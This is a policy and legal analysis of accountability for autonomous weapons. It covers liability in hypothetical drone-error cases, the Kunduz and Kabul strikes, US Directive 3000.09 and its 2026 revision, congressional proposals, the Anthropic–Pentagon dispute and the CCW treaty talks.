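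The commander didn't intend to hit civilians and had no reason to expect it. Command responsibility doesn't apply, because neither the drone nor the operator committed a crime. She could still face discipline for carelessness, for example if she never checked when someone had last looked at the area.

If commanders made one such release every day for a year, each with a 1 percent risk of a wrong attack, the chance of at least one wrong attack would be about 97 percent. A general who approved the policy could therefore be nearly certain that civilians would die, even though each company commander faced only a small risk. Prosecutors normally have to prove intent for a particular attack, so this near certainty probably wouldn't help them. The same is true of artillery and bombing, which also kill some civilians in any long war.

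*The certifying official* approved the software for this use. The official did nothing wrong if the tests were thorough, but might bear some criminal responsibility if they were careless. In her 2025 article, Bo cites legal scholar Paola Gaeta's argument that a serious failure to carry out a required weapons review could create such responsibility, but no court seems to have tested this argument.

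*The manufacturer* can't be a defendant at the ICC, which tries only individuals. The families might sue it in a national court, but they would usually have to show that the product was defective or the company careless. An error rate of one in 1,000 doesn't prove either, especially if the company disclosed the figure.

*The state* is responsible for what its armed forces do, but it owes reparations only if they broke a rule of international law. If the commander took all feasible precautions and made a reasonable mistake, the armed forces may not have broken one. International lawyers disagree about how far an honest mistake excuses a state. It is therefore possible that nobody is legally responsible for the three deaths.

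**A reported defect.** Now suppose that, a week earlier, another unit reported that the software mistook minibuses for armored vehicles at dusk. Engineers found that this happened in 5 percent of encounters. The commander releases her drones at dusk anyway. If each met one minibus, the chance of at least one wrong attack would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 percent.

*The operator* should have objected if he had seen the report. If he hadn't, there is little reason to blame him, but he is the easiest person to identify. Bo describes how investigators continued to focus on the pilot as automation took over more of the flying. An army could similarly blame a junior soldier for a decision others made.

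*The commander* may have been reckless if she read the report, particularly if she knew that minibuses might use the road. Prosecutors relying on Additional Protocol I would have a plausible case, though they would have to persuade a court to treat the drone's mistake as an attack on civilians. The case would be much weaker at the ICC, because a 40 percent risk is far from virtual certainty. If the report was in her briefing papers and she didn't read it, a military court could find her negligent. Her superior could be charged under command responsibility only if the commander had committed a crime.

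*The certifying official* is probably more to blame than the commander if the official received the report and did nothing, since withdrawing the certification would have protected civilians from every unit that used the software. An official who is a military officer could be charged with dereliction, while a civilian might only lose their job, depending on national law.

The manufacturer would face greater legal risk if it had known about the defect and kept quiet. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, protects companies that build military equipment to government specifications, provided they warn the government of dangers it doesn't know about. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains a newer case, *Hencely v. Fluor*. A soldier injured by a suicide bomber in Afghanistan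 sued the bomber's employer, a military contractor, for poor supervision. In April 2026 the Court ruled 6 to 3 that federal law did not block the suit, because the contractor was accused of violating the military's instructions.

An American soldier brought *Hencely*, which concerned the supervision of a worker, not a faulty weapon. Foreign families would still have to persuade an American court to hear their case and apply a law that helps them. Congress could also restore the contractors' protection. Even so, the ruling makes it harder for a company that ignored a requirement to report defects to use its work for the military as a defense.

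*The state* would have the weakest defense. Launching at dusk despite the report would probably breach the duty to take feasible precautions. Spadaro notes that this breach can make the state responsible, although it is not an international crime. The families' lawyers would not need to prove what any officer intended.

A defect report changes the outcome for almost everybody, which could discourage an army from collecting such reports. A commander who never hears about defects is harder to convict than one who does. The law partly addresses this because superiors can also be judged on what they *should* have known. A military could go further by making it an offense to suppress or ignore a defect report. That offense would be easier to prove than an intention to kill civilians.

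### State responsibility and war torts

Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do, and it may have to pay compensation for breaches. If a state's soldiers launch a drone, the drone's attack counts as the state's conduct. This removes much of the difficulty about intent. The state is responsible whether the operator, the commander or the engineer made the crucial mistake, as long as their combined conduct broke the law.

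Getting the state to pay is harder. The victims' government usually has to bring the claim, and it may be weak or may not want to offend the attacker. Courts in one country generally can't hear claims about another country's military operations. American law also bars suits against the federal government over its combat activities in wartime. In 1996, almost eight years after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed, without admitting legal liability. By then Iran had taken the case to the International Court of Justice.

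*War Torts* (2016), by the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, proposes a remedy modeled on tort law, under which a driver who injures a pedestrian may owe compensation without having committed a crime. Crootof argues that criminal law fits autonomous weapons badly because there may be no one who intended a violation or acted recklessly. A "war tort" would be a serious violation of international humanitarian law for which the state is responsible, whether or not anyone is guilty of a crime.

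In a 2022 article, Crootof extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks. In the ten-drone case, the reported defect would give the families a claim under either version of the proposal. If no defect had been known, they would probably need the broader 2022 version, since the army might not have broken any rule.

Payments could also change how armies use these weapons. Suppose the state had to pay $500,000 for each death, and one release in every 100 caused three deaths. The payments would average $15,000 per release, three times the price of ten $500 drones. A military that had to include this in the cost exchange would have good reason to fund better testing. The average would be $180 if the state paid $6,000 per death, as the United States did after one of its best-known mistakes.

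Crootof's proposal for war torts has drawbacks. A rich state might treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians, and investigators would have trouble verifying claims in enemy territory. Few governments are likely to accept a treaty that makes them pay for lawful attacks. Crootof intends war torts to exist alongside war crimes, but a government might offer money partly to avoid a trial. Still, compensation doesn't depend on finding a guilty person, so it addresses the part of the responsibility gap that criminal law handles worst.

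### What happened after Kunduz and Kabul

Two American attacks show that people can also choose the wrong target. On October 3, 2015, an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour, killing 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the charity that ran the hospital, had given its coordinates to the US military days earlier. The crew was looking for a different building that the Taliban had seized. The aircraft had taken off in a hurry without a full briefing, and a communications failure kept the crew from receiving updated information. When the targeting system pointed to an empty field, the crew searched for a building that matched the description and chose the hospital.

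The US military's inquiry found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. The penalties included reprimands and removal from command, but nobody faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command, said that people typically reserve the term "war crimes" for intentional acts. The United States paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured, and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

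On August 29, 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone crew followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bombing. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organization. Its missile strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The top American general called it a "righteous strike", and the Pentagon did not admit the mistake until more than two weeks later.

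Air Force investigators blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of law. They also found that the surveillance video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch. In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would not punish anyone. It had offered the family condolence payments and help leaving Afghanistan.

These cases support Heller's point that the gap exists without autonomous weapons. People chose both targets and had time to look at them, yet no one went on trial. Kunduz was also closer to the ten-drone case with a reported defect than to an unforeseeable accident, because the military already had the hospital's coordinates but didn't get them to the crew in a usable form. In some cases of this kind, the treaties would have allowed tougher action than the United States took, so part of the gap comes from unwillingness to prosecute.

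Bo quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how people in a targeting process avoid responsibility. The commander blames the intelligence, the analyst blames the commander's demands, and "everyone involved can tell themselves they are not responsible." Software brings more people and companies into the process. As of May 2025, Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if their weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching.

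Autonomy would probably make investigations harder. In Kunduz and Kabul, investigators had crews to question and recordings to review, while a jammed drone may leave only its launch orders and some wreckage. Requiring a person to approve each attack would preserve a witness, though it wouldn't ensure that anyone used the testimony well. The military investigated itself in both Kunduz and Kabul. MSF asked for an inquiry by an independent international commission, but the commission needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan and did not get it.

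## What do governments require now?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so each government mostly sets its own rules within the general law of war. The United States has one of the most detailed public policies, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive sets standards for designing and testing weapons and requires senior officials to review some of them, but it does not require a person to approve each engagement.

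### What the American directive demands

The main standard in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This standard covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The directive's glossary doesn't define "appropriate". Other standards are more concrete. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions the system will take by itself. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request further input from an operator.

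Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before approving development, they check, among other things, whether the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Before approving fielding, they need a completed legal review and evidence that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. If the software, targets or surroundings later change substantially, the weapon has to go through both reviews again.

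The table applies the exemptions to some typical weapons.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drone that homes in on a vehicle its operator selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself under supervision | No | It defends a crewed vessel against objects in a fast or massed attack |
| Supervised gun that protects a ground robot from drones | No | It defends an uncrewed vehicle against objects |
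| The same gun with a mode for selecting and shooting people | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only equipment as targets |
| Loitering munition that searches a road for any tank | Yes | An operator hasn't selected a particular tank or formation |
| Autonomous jammer that disables enemy radios | No | It is nonlethal and uses no physical force |
| Antitank mine | No | The directive doesn't apply to mines |

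The defensive exemptions are sensible, since the targets are usually missiles or drones and the crew has only seconds to act. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is easier to exploit because it depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. The Bullfrog machine gun, for example, should need no senior review if the Marines plan to use it only with an operator approving each shot, even if it could fire by itself. The directive partly guards against abuse by requiring officials to document why a weapon is exempt and barring commanders from using it outside the exemption without approval.

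In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who conduct the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. Human Rights Watch criticized the 2023 text for still allowing waivers. The law of war and the separate testing requirements still apply under a waiver, but senior officials no longer have to confirm that the military has complied with them.

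It is unclear how often these reviews happen. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed a review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The process, which CSIS has called "incredibly rigorous", may have discouraged the services from proposing weapons that would need a review, or the exemptions may have covered everything they wanted. The Pentagon has said little since 2019 about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted in June.

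### The revision ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires an annual review of it. The memorandum doesn't list the changes he wants. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also for systems that are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A drone that keeps attacking after it loses its radio link would have trouble meeting that definition under a strict reading.

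The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a revised directive by early December, three months after the deadline. It may be late, or it may have issued an update without publishing it. The memorandum doesn't require publication, and it provides for a separate classified annex. The 2023 version is therefore the latest one the public can read.

A week after the order, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also made a strategic argument that is less common in this debate, that an enemy could gain by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong people. American forces depend on other countries for bases and permission to fly overhead, and a country might withdraw these after an accident on its territory. Gallego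 asked whether the Pentagon had studied this danger and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in their territory. He wanted answers to his six questions by June 26.

Gallego hadn't received a reply when he spoke to the news site NOTUS the following week. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 rewrite, was less worried. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he said he trusts the military to prioritize reliable weapons, though he would welcome a law that protects the human role in decisions about force. Commanders do have reason to want reliable weapons, since unreliable ones might hit their own troops, but they have less reason to prevent mistakes that harm only foreign civilians.

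A defense official told NOTUS that Pentagon policy ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the directive maintains this. The directive's 2023 text contains no such requirement. The official's statement could still be accurate if launching a weapon counts as the critical decision. In that case, a drone could choose its own target after launch and still fit the official's description.

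### What Congress requires and may add

AGORA's text of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must explain the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, but the secretary can put details in a classified annex.

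The law also applies to any directive that replaces the current one, so renaming the directive wouldn't avoid it. But the military could use a weapon for a month before Congress hears about the waiver. The law also doesn't require officials to report a weapon they classify as exempt, because it needs no waiver. If the revised directive exempted more weapons or dropped the senior reviews, Congress could receive fewer notices while the military fielded more autonomous weapons.

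The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for fiscal 2027, finished on June 10, would go further. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process and its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop them on its own. It would also require records of how a system selected its targets and a central database of failures and near misses, and it would bar AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

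The draft is stricter than the directive in one respect. It would require covered systems to let operators supervise them, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control. Read literally, the Senate language would rule out a drone that hunts for targets with no link to an operator. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so its sponsors probably didn't intend a ban that broad. They may regard a preset rule for aborting as enough.

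Testing is another weak point. The draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to confirm that these weapons work against a real enemy, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December, so none of this was law. Most of the language came from a Democratic bill, but the committee's Republican majority had accepted it, which gives it a better chance than a typical opposition proposal. The House and Senate have to agree on a final text, however, and they can drop provisions like these at that stage.

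### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Some limits on military AI have come from the companies that supply it. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The refusal led to an open dispute in February 2026 with the Pentagon, which wanted permission for "any lawful use" (Lieber Institute, *Human Responsibility Retained*, 2026).

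Pentagon officials said that law and policy already governed these uses and that a private company shouldn't dictate how the military operates. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that current AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and would put American troops and civilians at risk. But he said such weapons might one day be important for national defense.

When Anthropic wouldn't relax its limit, the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk. OpenAI then reached an agreement with the Pentagon that, according to the Lieber Institute, referred to existing policy requirements for human control. This is a weaker restriction than Anthropic's, because the directive allows fully autonomous weapons that pass review. OpenAI said its contract was tied to the policies in force at the time, so a looser directive wouldn't automatically loosen the contract.

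Anthropic sued the government. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related one. In June The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* described the feud as ongoing.

The June memorandum made the Pentagon's position in the dispute general policy. Contracts must ensure that no company can block, disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without government approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) takes this to cover AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

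That may be broader than the text. A contract term that forbids a use doesn't physically stop the military from doing anything, but a model trained to refuse certain requests might. The difference matters because AI companies typically rely on both contract terms and trained refusals.

The Pentagon has a strong case that a supplier shouldn't be able to switch off a system in the middle of a war. Its case that today's models are reliable enough to choose targets is weaker, and its own senior reviewers should judge that. If the Pentagon disclosed more about what those reviewers had examined, outsiders would have less reason to want companies to set limits.

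The company's limit allowed the military to use Claude in Maven, the American targeting software, because people made the final decisions. A supplier that keeps its model out of autonomous weapons may therefore still contribute to attacks that people approve without checking them properly.

### Control or care

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Most states that want a new protocol favor a two-part approach. It would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as those whose effects the user can't predict or limit, and allow the rest under restrictions, for example on what they may attack, where and for how long.

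How much the first part would change depends on which weapons it bans. Banning only weapons that already break the law would mostly clarify existing duties. The ICRC and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots want the ban to also cover autonomous weapons that target people, some of which armies consider lawful.

Many states want to require "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over the weapons that remain legal, from design through use. More than 70 states supported this or the similar phrase "meaningful human control" at a meeting in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute. The American delegation rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

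The two phrases could lead to different judgments of the same launch, because "care" is about how conscientiously a person decides and "control" is about what that person can make the weapon do. Suppose a commander carefully checks recent images, honestly believes an area is empty, and releases drones that nobody can predict or recall. She has probably acted with good faith and care, but she may have had very little control over what the drones attacked.

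The two phrases differ less than people arguing over them suggest, because "context-appropriate" is also flexible. Limits on targets, area and time could count as control, at least where civilians are unlikely to be present. Neither phrase clearly requires a person to approve each engagement.

The Lieber Institute lists three recurring American arguments: existing law already requires human judgment about distinction, proportionality and precautions; fixed standards would handicap armies whose enemies ignore those standards; and responsibility already lies with the people who design, approve and use the weapon. The second argument is strongest where jamming or speed makes human approval impractical. The third is less reassuring because a person can be responsible in principle and still face no consequences, and nobody went on trial for the attacks in Kunduz or Kabul.

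### The night "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Supporters of a treaty arrived at the CCW's review conference in November 2026 with considerable momentum. In September, an expert group had agreed on a "set of elements" for a possible agreement. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations to produce a protocol in 2027 (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A Peruvian diplomat due to chair the relevant committee then suggested taking until 2028. In a United Nations vote on October 29, 163 countries supported a resolution on the subject (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

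But the CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The text then shrank, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account that openly favors a treaty.

| When | Proposed task | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | |
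| Friday afternoon, November 20 | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | It would mainly spell out existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday morning | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The result no longer had to be a protocol |
| Final text, November 21 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" were gone |

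Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly told others that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. Russia also maintained that existing law covers these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist. The available accounts blame both countries, but Løvold describes Russia as the one still refusing in the final hours.

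The decision commits states to send experts to meetings in 2027 and 2028 to work on a text and recommend whether it should be binding. The decision doesn't commit any state to adopt the result, accept a ban or stop developing a weapon in the meantime. Either objector can still veto a protocol at the end.

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than the loss of "protocol". In 2019, on Russia's own initiative, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty five years later. But it had two advantages that the Geneva experts lack. It knew it was writing a convention, and the General Assembly could adopt the result by a vote.

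The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome of the Geneva talks a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate for binding rules. The title of Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, is a good summary of the outcome.

Support for a treaty is broad but probably a little weaker than campaigners suggest. Stop Killer Robots' headline is *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one.

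Those states could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did for antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No country could veto it, but it would bind only the countries that joined. Neither the United States nor Russia joined the mine or cluster munitions treaties, and several of Russia's neighbors have left the mine treaty since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Such a treaty might still discourage companies and allies from supplying the weapons it banned.

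### Five other national policies

Britain set out its position in a 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. China submitted a working paper to the Geneva talks the same year, and Russia submitted one in 2024. Israel's position is known mainly from its statements in Geneva. Ukraine's is the hardest to establish, because outsiders know about its rule on AI attacks largely from press reports.

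| Country | Stated policy | What would be forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Weapons that select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement" | Weapons without such involvement |
| China | Ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the others | Lethal weapons that act without human control throughout, can't be stopped, kill indiscriminately and evolve by learning |
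| Russia | Existing law is enough, and any discussion must respect states' defense interests | Nothing beyond existing law |
| Ukraine | A reported rule restricts AI in the last stage of an attack | Probably attacks on people in which AI makes the final choice |
| Israel | Existing law is enough if people exercise appropriate judgment | Nothing beyond existing law |

China's policy may forbid almost nothing, although it sounds closest to a ban. If the policy rules out only weapons that have all the listed features, adding an off switch would make a weapon acceptable. The policy would then forbid only weapons that armies have little use for, since they can't be stopped and kill indiscriminately. Chinese companies also sell armed drones. In 2019 the American defense secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese manufacturers were advertising some as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes.

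Russia's practice is harder to reconcile with the law it calls sufficient. In the Zaporizhzhia attack, it sent a drone that nobody could call off toward a gas station in a city. That is difficult to justify under the duty to take precautions, unless the station had some military use that Russia hasn't disclosed. The lack of an operator link didn't by itself make the attack illegal.

In Israel's case, it is unclear how much judgment people exercised. Reports of 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets are disputed, but the Lieber Institute treats them as established. It also says commanders accepted up to 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-ranking fighter. If these accounts are accurate, Israel's forces had a person in the loop but exercised far less judgment than Israeli diplomats describe.

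In Crimea, Ukraine has tested software that selects its own targets. These tests could comply with the narrower version of the Ukrainian rule if the targets are empty vehicles or radar equipment, but probably not if they include supply trucks, which normally have drivers.

British practice shows less evidence of a gap. British aircraft carry the Brimstone missile, whose original version could search a preset area for vehicles with its own radar. In Afghanistan the rules of engagement required a person to control the attack, so Britain added a laser guidance mode that let the crew pick out a particular vehicle. Britain made that decision in 2008, when its crews faced an enemy that could not jam them.
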